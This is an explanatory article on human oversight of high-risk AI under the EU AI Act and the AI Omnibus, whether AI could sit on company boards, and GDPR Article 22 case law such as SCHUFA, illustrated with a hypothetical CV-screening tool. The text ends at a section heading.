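# Human Oversight of High-Risk AI in EU Law, and Whether AI Can Replace Company Directors

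## Background: the EU AI Act, human oversight and company boards

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Separately, company law puts directors in charge of companies, and in most countries it assumes that directors are human.

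EU AI law and company law meet when a company uses AI in its own affairs. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), organisations increasingly rely on automated systems for decisions on social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit. Human oversight of these systems protects the people affected by the decisions, such as patients or job applicants. When software also helps a board choose which rival to buy, it matters under company law who made the decision and who is answerable to the company if it goes wrong.

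### What the AI Act covers

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition covers a program that has learned from past hires which applicants to recommend, but not a spreadsheet that adds up columns, because the spreadsheet infers nothing. It also covers older expert systems, which reason from rules and facts entered by human experts, and AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act.

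The Act's main duties fall on providers and deployers. If a software firm builds a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The chain is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A chain that commissioned its own ranking program, put it into service under its own name and used it would have the duties of both. Someone who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer.

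The Act's requirements depend on risk. It bans some practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems and lighter disclosure duties on chatbots and deepfakes. Other systems face no requirements, and the European Commission estimated when it prepared its proposal that these would make up about 85% of AI systems.

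A system can become high-risk in two ways. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes stand-alone systems, which count as high-risk because of the area in which people use them. The Act lists eight such areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration
- the administration of justice

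The other high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, if those products need an outside conformity check.

The ranking program belongs to the employment area and could still be high-risk even if a recruiter signed every rejection letter. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that weighs heavily in a hiring decision can count as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). Running a company is not one of the eight areas. The European Commission also states that the Act does not "require any particular internal governance within the company". However, a provider of high-risk AI must have a quality management system that assigns responsibilities to management and staff.

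### What a board does

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but only through human beings who act for it. The board of directors, at the top of the company, sets strategy, appoints senior managers, approves the largest transactions and monitors risks. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty. Company laws typically require them to maintain adequate risk management and internal controls and to monitor the company's activities, as Hickman and Petrin (2021) note in *Trustworthy AI and Corporate Governance*, a study of AI ethics from the standpoint of company law.

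British and American companies have a one-tier board. The executives who run the business sit on it with non-executive directors, whose job is largely to question and check the executives. German public companies have two tiers. A management board runs the company, and a separate supervisory board appoints its members, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. Nobody may sit on both boards. In larger German companies, the employees elect part of the supervisory board.

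The board's structure affects what powers an AI would gain from a seat. Members of a one-tier board vote on how to run the business. A German supervisory board may not take over management, but some transactions need its consent, so its members mainly monitor management and vote on whether to block those transactions.

Deciding, advising and supervising are separate jobs in either structure. In a takeover, for example, an investment bank advises by valuing the target and recommending a price, but it has no vote. The directors decide whether to approve the bid. Their vote commits the company, and they can be liable for it. The non-executives or supervisory board members supervise by checking how the managers prepared the deal, and they can withhold their consent. In practice, if directors approve every recommendation without reading it, the adviser has in effect made the choice, even though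 the directors have decided in law. An AI adviser can acquire the same kind of influence without being given a vote.

### Assisted, augmented and autonomous AI

Hickman and Petrin distinguish three roles for AI in management, which they take from work by the management researcher Vegard Kolbjørnsrud and colleagues.

Assisted AI does narrow tasks with little or no autonomy. In a boardroom, it might summarize several hundred pages of meeting papers or draft the minutes.

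Augmented AI helps with harder problems by supplying information and advice that people could not easily get otherwise. It might simulate how a takeover would turn out at different prices and recommend a bid, which the directors then accept or reject. Humans keep the decision rights or, at most, share them with the system, for example under a rule that no bid goes ahead unless both the directors and the system approve it.

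Autonomous AI weighs the options and decides by itself. It would pick the target, set the price and submit the offer without a vote by the directors.

A system's role depends partly on who makes the decisions, so even a very powerful model is an adviser if it only writes memos for directors. Hickman and Petrin thought it plausible that AI might eventually take over corporate leadership altogether, leaving humans a marginal role. They also cited the opposing view of the legal scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche, who argued in 2020 that new technologies were unlikely to replace existing mechanisms of corporate governance.

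### The 2019 Guidelines

Much of the EU's thinking on human oversight goes back to a non-binding document. In 2018 the Commission appointed an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a first draft that December and received more than 500 comments on it. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Trustworthy AI, in the group's account, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group started from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and drew seven requirements from them:

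- Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to oversee it.
- Technical robustness and safety: systems should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
- Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and why it reached a given result.
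- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and developers should consider its effects on the environment.
- Accountability: someone should answer for what a system does, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have a way to obtain redress.

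The Guidelines cover human agency and oversight under one heading. Agency concerns users and the people affected by a decision. They should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system and, where possible, challenge it. They should also have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when it has legal or similarly significant effects. Hickman and Petrin give hiring and firing as the obvious corporate example. Oversight concerns the people who control the system, and is meant to keep the system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. Hickman and Petrin conclude that the Guidelines leave no room for fully autonomous management of a company.

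The expert group also recommended that management and the board evaluate the AI systems a company develops, buys or uses, and that critical concerns about them be raised to that level. Hickman and Petrin found this uncontroversial but short on detail. The group did not explain how directors and managers should divide the work, or whether a company needs a chief AI officer or a board committee on AI. It is also unclear whether most boards know enough to evaluate these systems without long training or outside experts.

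### Three modes of oversight

The Guidelines name three ways to organise oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The supermarket chain's ranking program can illustrate all of them.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. For example, a recruiter opens each application, sees the program's score and decides whether to reject the applicant.

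With a human on the loop, people intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in operation. The chain's recruiters help set the criteria in advance. The program then sends rejections by itself, and a recruiter follows the results and steps in if something looks wrong, for instance if the program starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.

A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. The chain's head of personnel might allow the program for hiring warehouse workers but not store managers, compare the numbers of men and women hired each quarter, and withdraw the program if the figures are bad.

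*Human oversight of AI systems*, In Principle's legal commentary on the Act, says that human-in-the-loop oversight rules out a fully automated process, while the other two modes permit one. It treats command as control over aggregate results. If AI decides on pay rises, the person in command checks that the system keeps within a set level of parity but does not review individual rises. The Guidelines describe command somewhat more broadly, including the ability to override a decision made by the system. The modes therefore overlap, and a company can combine them. For example, a recruiter can be in the loop on each application while the head of personnel remains in command of the program.

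Closer human involvement also has drawbacks. Hickman and Petrin recount that Amazon began to use AI in recruitment in 2014, and that the system favoured men because the data it had received were imbalanced. A recruiter who approves recommendations one at a time may not notice this skew because it shows up in the totals, although someone who looks only at totals will miss an individual applicant whom the program rejected by mistake. The expert group conceded that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Hickman and Petrin think such intervention is unlikely to make sense in corporate management if companies want any gain in efficiency, but they consider the other two modes feasible there.

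### From guidelines to law

The Commission moved towards binding rules in the *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Feedback on the Guidelines had shown that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but, in many economic sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces in *TITLE I*, defined AI as software built with certain listed techniques and working towards "human-defined objectives". The final definition has no list of techniques and includes implicit objectives, so a system can fall under the Act even if nobody stated its objectives.

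The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and was published in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its preamble refers to the 2019 Guidelines by name, and Article 14 makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

That requirement does not yet apply. Lawmakers had planned to start the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became the AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, the delay was needed because the technical standards for providers and the national authorities that would supervise them were late. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once such support was available, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone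 systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the AI Omnibus give the following schedule.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the first prohibitions |
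| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
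| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus removed machinery from the main product list. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many systems will remain outside the high-risk rules for a time after these dates. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Under the AI Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model get the same exemption. If the software firm sells its ranking program to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged program to private employers in 2028 and later without meeting the Act's oversight requirement.

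## What the AI Act requires of providers, deployers and overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The provider classifies its own system before selling it or putting it into service, and national market surveillance authorities can check the classification. It depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

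### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act refers to two annexes, one for each high-risk category. Annex I lists the EU safety laws for regulated products. The AI can be a safety component of such a product or the product itself.

The AI Omnibus clarified that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger qualifies, but software that only shortens waiting times does not, unless a malfunction would put someone in danger. An outside assessment that concerns only matters such as radio interference no longer makes a product's AI high-risk.

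Article 14 applies directly to only some of these products. Aircraft, cars and, since the Omnibus, machinery are listed in a part of Annex I for which sector laws are to contain equivalent requirements. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where product law already provides at least the same protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

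Annex III lists uses of AI within the eight sensitive areas. A system is high-risk under the annex only if its use is listed, so the employment area does not cover software that plans a staff canteen's menu. For recruitment, the list covers systems that target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

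### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software on the list plays only a small part in a decision. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which might apply to hiring as follows:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
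- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, it might show after a hiring round that one store applied stricter criteria than before.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

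The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Under EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will perform at work. A program that ranks applicants profiles each of them, so its provider cannot claim the exemption even if the program only makes a first suggestion.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information required.

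### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to explain these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026.

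Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox in *EU AI Act* (2026). This fits the Act's structure. If a human reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape the oversight requirement by promising human oversight, and nobody would have to check whether the reviewer understood the system or could overrule it.

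Human work can still matter under Article 6(3), but the exemption depends on what the AI contributes. A program that scores applicants before a recruiter sees them can shape the recruiter's opinion, whereas one that corrects the spelling in the recruiter's finished assessment leaves its substance unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

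The draft guidelines also require any limit on a system's use to be clear and consistent across all of the company's material. Suppose a company markets a general-purpose assistant for every kind of office work and shows it comparing job candidates in a demonstration, but excludes recruitment in its terms of service. The exclusion would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, because the company's other material promotes that use.

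Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that classifies its system differently will need well-reasoned documentation.

### What Article 14 requires of the system

*Article 14* has five paragraphs, and the Omnibus left all of them unchanged.

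Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and to include suitable tools for this in the interface. A system that produces decisions nobody can inspect or change would fail this requirement, however diligent its users were.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight is especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump in its guide to Article 14. A physical fault in the device corrupts a blood reading, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because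 no doctor has checked it. The model may have been accurate on correct readings, but a doctor could still have caught the error by checking the dose.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the pump, a built-in measure might be an alarm and a manual stop, while the clinic might have a doctor review each patient's doses on a fixed schedule. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before the system goes on the market, so it cannot leave the deployer to work out the oversight alone.

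Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- **Understand and monitor:** properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions.
- **Remain aware of automation bias:** keep in mind the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.
- **Interpret:** read the output correctly, using the tools and methods available.
- **Override:** decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse its output.
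- **Intervene or stop:** interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph does not require the overseer to review every output, and it sets no minimum review time or minimum number of decisions to overturn. Its only requirement on automation bias is awareness, but someone who knows about the bias may still give in to it.

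The reference to a safe state matters because switching a system off can be dangerous. A recruitment program can stop safely because the applications can be reviewed later, but a pump that stops without warning may leave a patient without insulin, so its stop procedure needs some way to continue the treatment.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a stadium's cameras with a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The stadium therefore may not turn away a visitor the system flags as banned if only one guard has confirmed the match.

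The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove the check in situations where a false match does serious harm.

*Article 26* still restricts police who run biometric identification after the event, for instance on recorded footage. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output. They need some other basis for the decision, but not a second reviewer.

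### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it likes, provided it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has specified.

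Each of these conditions rules out a different kind of person who oversees in name only. A trainee who has never learned how the system fails lacks competence, while an experienced clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a recommendation lacks authority. Support is less precise, but it can reasonably include enough time and access to the relevant files.

The Omnibus relaxed a related duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 did not change, so the people who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training for that task.

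The deployer's other duties supply the overseer with information and give the overseer's warnings some effect. The deployer must:

- use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it works;
- ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
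- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority, if it has reason to think that proper use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

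A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence notes. The maximum is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. Providers face the same maximum if their systems do not meet Article 14. National authorities handle most cases, but the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

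The two articles impose no duties on the overseer personally. An employer might discipline a recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it, but the employer itself must answer to the authority and will need evidence that it assigned the task properly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists missing documentation of human oversight among the common gaps at smaller companies.

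### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained most of Article 14. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The final text combines elements of both positions.

| Point | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council position, 2022 | Parliament position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
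|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's knowledge of capacities and limitations | "Fully understand" | "Understand" | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Overseer's qualifications | Mentioned only in the preamble | Competence, training and authority | Competence, qualifications, training and resources | Competence, training, authority and support |
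| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | Same | Halt in a safe state, with exceptions | Halt in a safe state, without those exceptions |
| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Two people confirm separately, with an exception for police and border uses | Two competent, trained people with authority confirm | Separate confirmation by two such people, with the Council's exception |
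| Annex III systems | Always high-risk | Exempt if the output is purely accessory | High-risk only if they pose a significant risk | Exempt if they pose no significant risk and meet a listed condition, but never if they profile people |

Changing "fully" to "properly" made the duty more realistic. The European Commission acknowledges on its page about the Act that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. If even the developer cannot trace a result through the model, a recruiter cannot fully understand the system. "Properly" suggests knowing enough to do the task. For example, the recruiter should know that the program handles unusual CV layouts badly, but does not need to know how the model stores information.

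The new wording is also less definite. In theory, an authority could have held a provider to full understanding, but the provider can now argue about how much understanding is proper for a given job. The qualification requirement, by contrast, became stricter. The 2021 text mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in the preamble, while the final Act makes ensuring them a binding duty of the deployer.

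Parliament also wanted a general rule for all AI. Its proposed Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the Act to do their best to follow six principles from the 2019 Guidelines, beginning with human agency and oversight. Oversight would then have been at least a guiding principle for systems that are not high-risk, such as a program that plans delivery routes. The negotiators dropped the article, leaving only the preamble's reference to the Guidelines. The Omnibus has since inserted a different Article 4a, which allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

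### Standards and official guidance

Terms such as "properly" and "proportionate" leave many practical decisions to providers. The EU intended technical standards to settle some of these. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It does not yet give providers that presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

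Access to the drafting of these standards is also in dispute. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies develop the AI standards more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Who can follow the drafting matters because the standards will influence how much oversight people affected by AI get in practice.

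Even a finished standard would help providers more than deployers, because the presumption of conformity concerns the requirements for the system, including Article 14. An employer could buy a program that conforms to the standard and still breach Article 26 by giving oversight to someone without the authority to overrule the program.

Until the standards are available, the AESIA guide offers more practical advice, recommending measures for each paragraph of Article 14. AESIA developed it through Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide is not binding, and the December 2025 version predates the Omnibus, though Article 14 has not changed since.

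AESIA recommends addressing automation bias with a forced-error mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users notice them. Unlike an on-screen warning, this gives the deployer evidence about how its overseers behave. To help people interpret the output, AESIA recommends explanations in language suited to each reader and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. In its example of a system that grants social aid, a rejected family should learn under what conditions it would have qualified.

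The guide also calls for a governance model that brings together business managers, technical staff, lawyers and auditors. It says everyone who works with the system should be trained and then evaluated on what they have learned. Much of the remaining advice refers readers to AESIA's guides on transparency and risk management, since people cannot oversee a system unless someone has explained to them how it works and what its risks are.

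### A CV-screening tool from provider to overseer

To see how these duties fit together, suppose the software firm builds the supermarket chain's ranking program on another company's large language model, and the chain uses it to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI recruitment tool typically works. The tool first extracts information such as qualifications and past jobs from each CV. It then converts the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and calculates a score, often by measuring how similar the two lists are. Finally, it ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, which recruiters use to make the decision.

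**The provider** must classify the program as high-risk because it filters applications and profiles applicants. The provider must then find out where errors can occur and give the overseer a way to detect them. If the program may misread an unusual CV layout, the interface could show the original document beside the extracted information. If it ranks people by similarity to the job description, the instructions should explain that a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well. Recruiters must also be able to move an applicant up the list, see applicants the program left out, and turn off the ranking without losing the applications.

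The firm may struggle to get the information it needs for this. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, developed questions that providers can use to check a recruitment system against the Act. They found that a firm building on another company's model may lack technical details needed to show compliance, which can also make it harder for the employer to oversee the system. Under the Act as amended by the Omnibus, the model's supplier and the firm must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The firm remains responsible for the finished program, so it should settle these terms before choosing a model.

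**The employer** first has to know that it is using such a tool. According to the IAPP article, companies asked to name their AI systems list three or four obvious ones, and then the personnel department mentions a screening tool it is piloting. Once the employer has identified the tool, it should choose an overseer who understands hiring, train that person on the tool's weaknesses, and put in writing that the overseer may change the shortlist or stop the tool. If the overseer also has to fill 40 vacancies by Friday, the employer should reduce that workload.

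The chain also has to tell applicants that it uses the program. If existing employees can apply, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It should check that the job description matches the actual work, because requiring an unnecessary driving licence will lower the scores of suitable people who don't have one. The chain may also have to give rejected applicants a meaningful explanation of the program's role in the decision.

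The chain could take on the provider's duties as well. Under the Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If a store manager used a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs, and the assistant's maker had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the chain could become responsible for meeting the design requirements of Article 14. It would have little chance of meeting them because it did not build the product.

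**The overseer** is the recruiter the chain has chosen. Before using a shortlist, she might compare some high-scoring and low-scoring CVs with the job's requirements. Suppose she finds several experienced warehouse workers near the bottom, all with an employment gap of a year or more. Their CVs show that most took parental leave, and the program appears to treat the gap as missing experience. She can disregard the scores, return these applicants to the list and stop the ranking while the chain investigates.

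Her discovery also creates duties for the chain. Women take parental leave more often than men, so the fault may lead to discrimination. If the chain has reason to believe that using the program as instructed poses this risk, it must suspend its use and inform the software firm and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Its recruiters would then have to review the applications by hand.

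## When human oversight counts as meaningful

The recruiter who found the parental-leave fault could change the shortlist, knew what a fault might look like and had time to look for one. If the recruiter had lacked the authority, the knowledge or the time, the supermarket chain would still have had a person reviewing its program, but the review would have achieved little. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter of the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody is overseeing it.

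This problem arose in EU law before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much human involvement is needed for a decision to fall outside this restriction.

### Article 22 GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the right as a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so a company can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

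The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave the decision to a machine if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

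The AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system whether or not a person makes the final decision, but Article 22's prohibition may not apply if a person is involved. This gives companies a reason to claim that a person decided. If the supermarket chain's program rejected applicants and a recruiter confirmed each list without opening it, the chain might say that the recruiter had rejected them.

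The EU's data protection regulators rejected that argument in their guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251rev.01. As Burns Media explains in a note for company lawyers, token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider the relevant data. The recruiter's confirmation would fail this test even if she had full authority to overrule the program, because she never looked at the applications.

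### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely the person is to repay a loan.

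A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

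In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint two years later. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that Article 22 bound SCHUFA because its score was itself a decision, not just preparation for the lender's decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with too low a score in almost all cases.

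The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court concluded that a company that calculates a score makes an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

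According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case. If it had, the court had to decide whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it. If a bank's loan officers formally approve or refuse every application but nearly always follow the score, the score can count as the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers. The Court did not say how often the officers would have to depart from the score for it to no longer count as the decision, or what a proper human review looks like.

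### Proving that the score decided

Later cases have largely concerned proof. Someone who has been turned down rarely knows what happened inside the company.

In one Austrian case, the speed of a rejection indicated that no human had reviewed it. A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to datenschutz notizen, the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. In September 2025 the authority applied Article 22 to KSV1870, the agency that had supplied the score, and prohibited the agency from scoring this consumer for automated decisions without consent.

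Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), was stricter in a case with less evidence. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court found that the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice after a bad score, and held that this was enough to give the man a right to an explanation. The higher court overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not identified any actual decision about him, and the possibility that a score could influence a decision was not enough.

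Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same problem on 21 October 2026, when it sent four cases against SCHUFA back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the test is whether a company's decision on a contract depended decisively on the score. The court also ruled that if a refusal follows shortly after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that the score caused it, so the applicant does not need the bank's internal files to prove the link.

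Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes that presumption but criticises the rest of the ruling. People can now demand details of the calculation only after a score has harmed them, for instance if it led to the refusal of a loan or a flat, so they have no right to check the weights before applying. The German and Austrian rulings leave the SCHUFA test in place but limit who can use it. The German cases concerned SCHUFA's old scoring model, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026.

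People who do qualify are entitled to a usable explanation. In February 2025 the CJEU held that the explanation must describe the procedure and its principles in a concise, transparent and intelligible form. Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that to meet these duties companies need explainable AI, which means methods that show how a system reached its result. The same information would help human reviewers, who otherwise have little basis for disagreeing with a score.

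Article 22 may change. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal separate from the AI Omnibus, would turn the right into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The proposal now goes into negotiations between the EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

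### Four conditions for effective oversight

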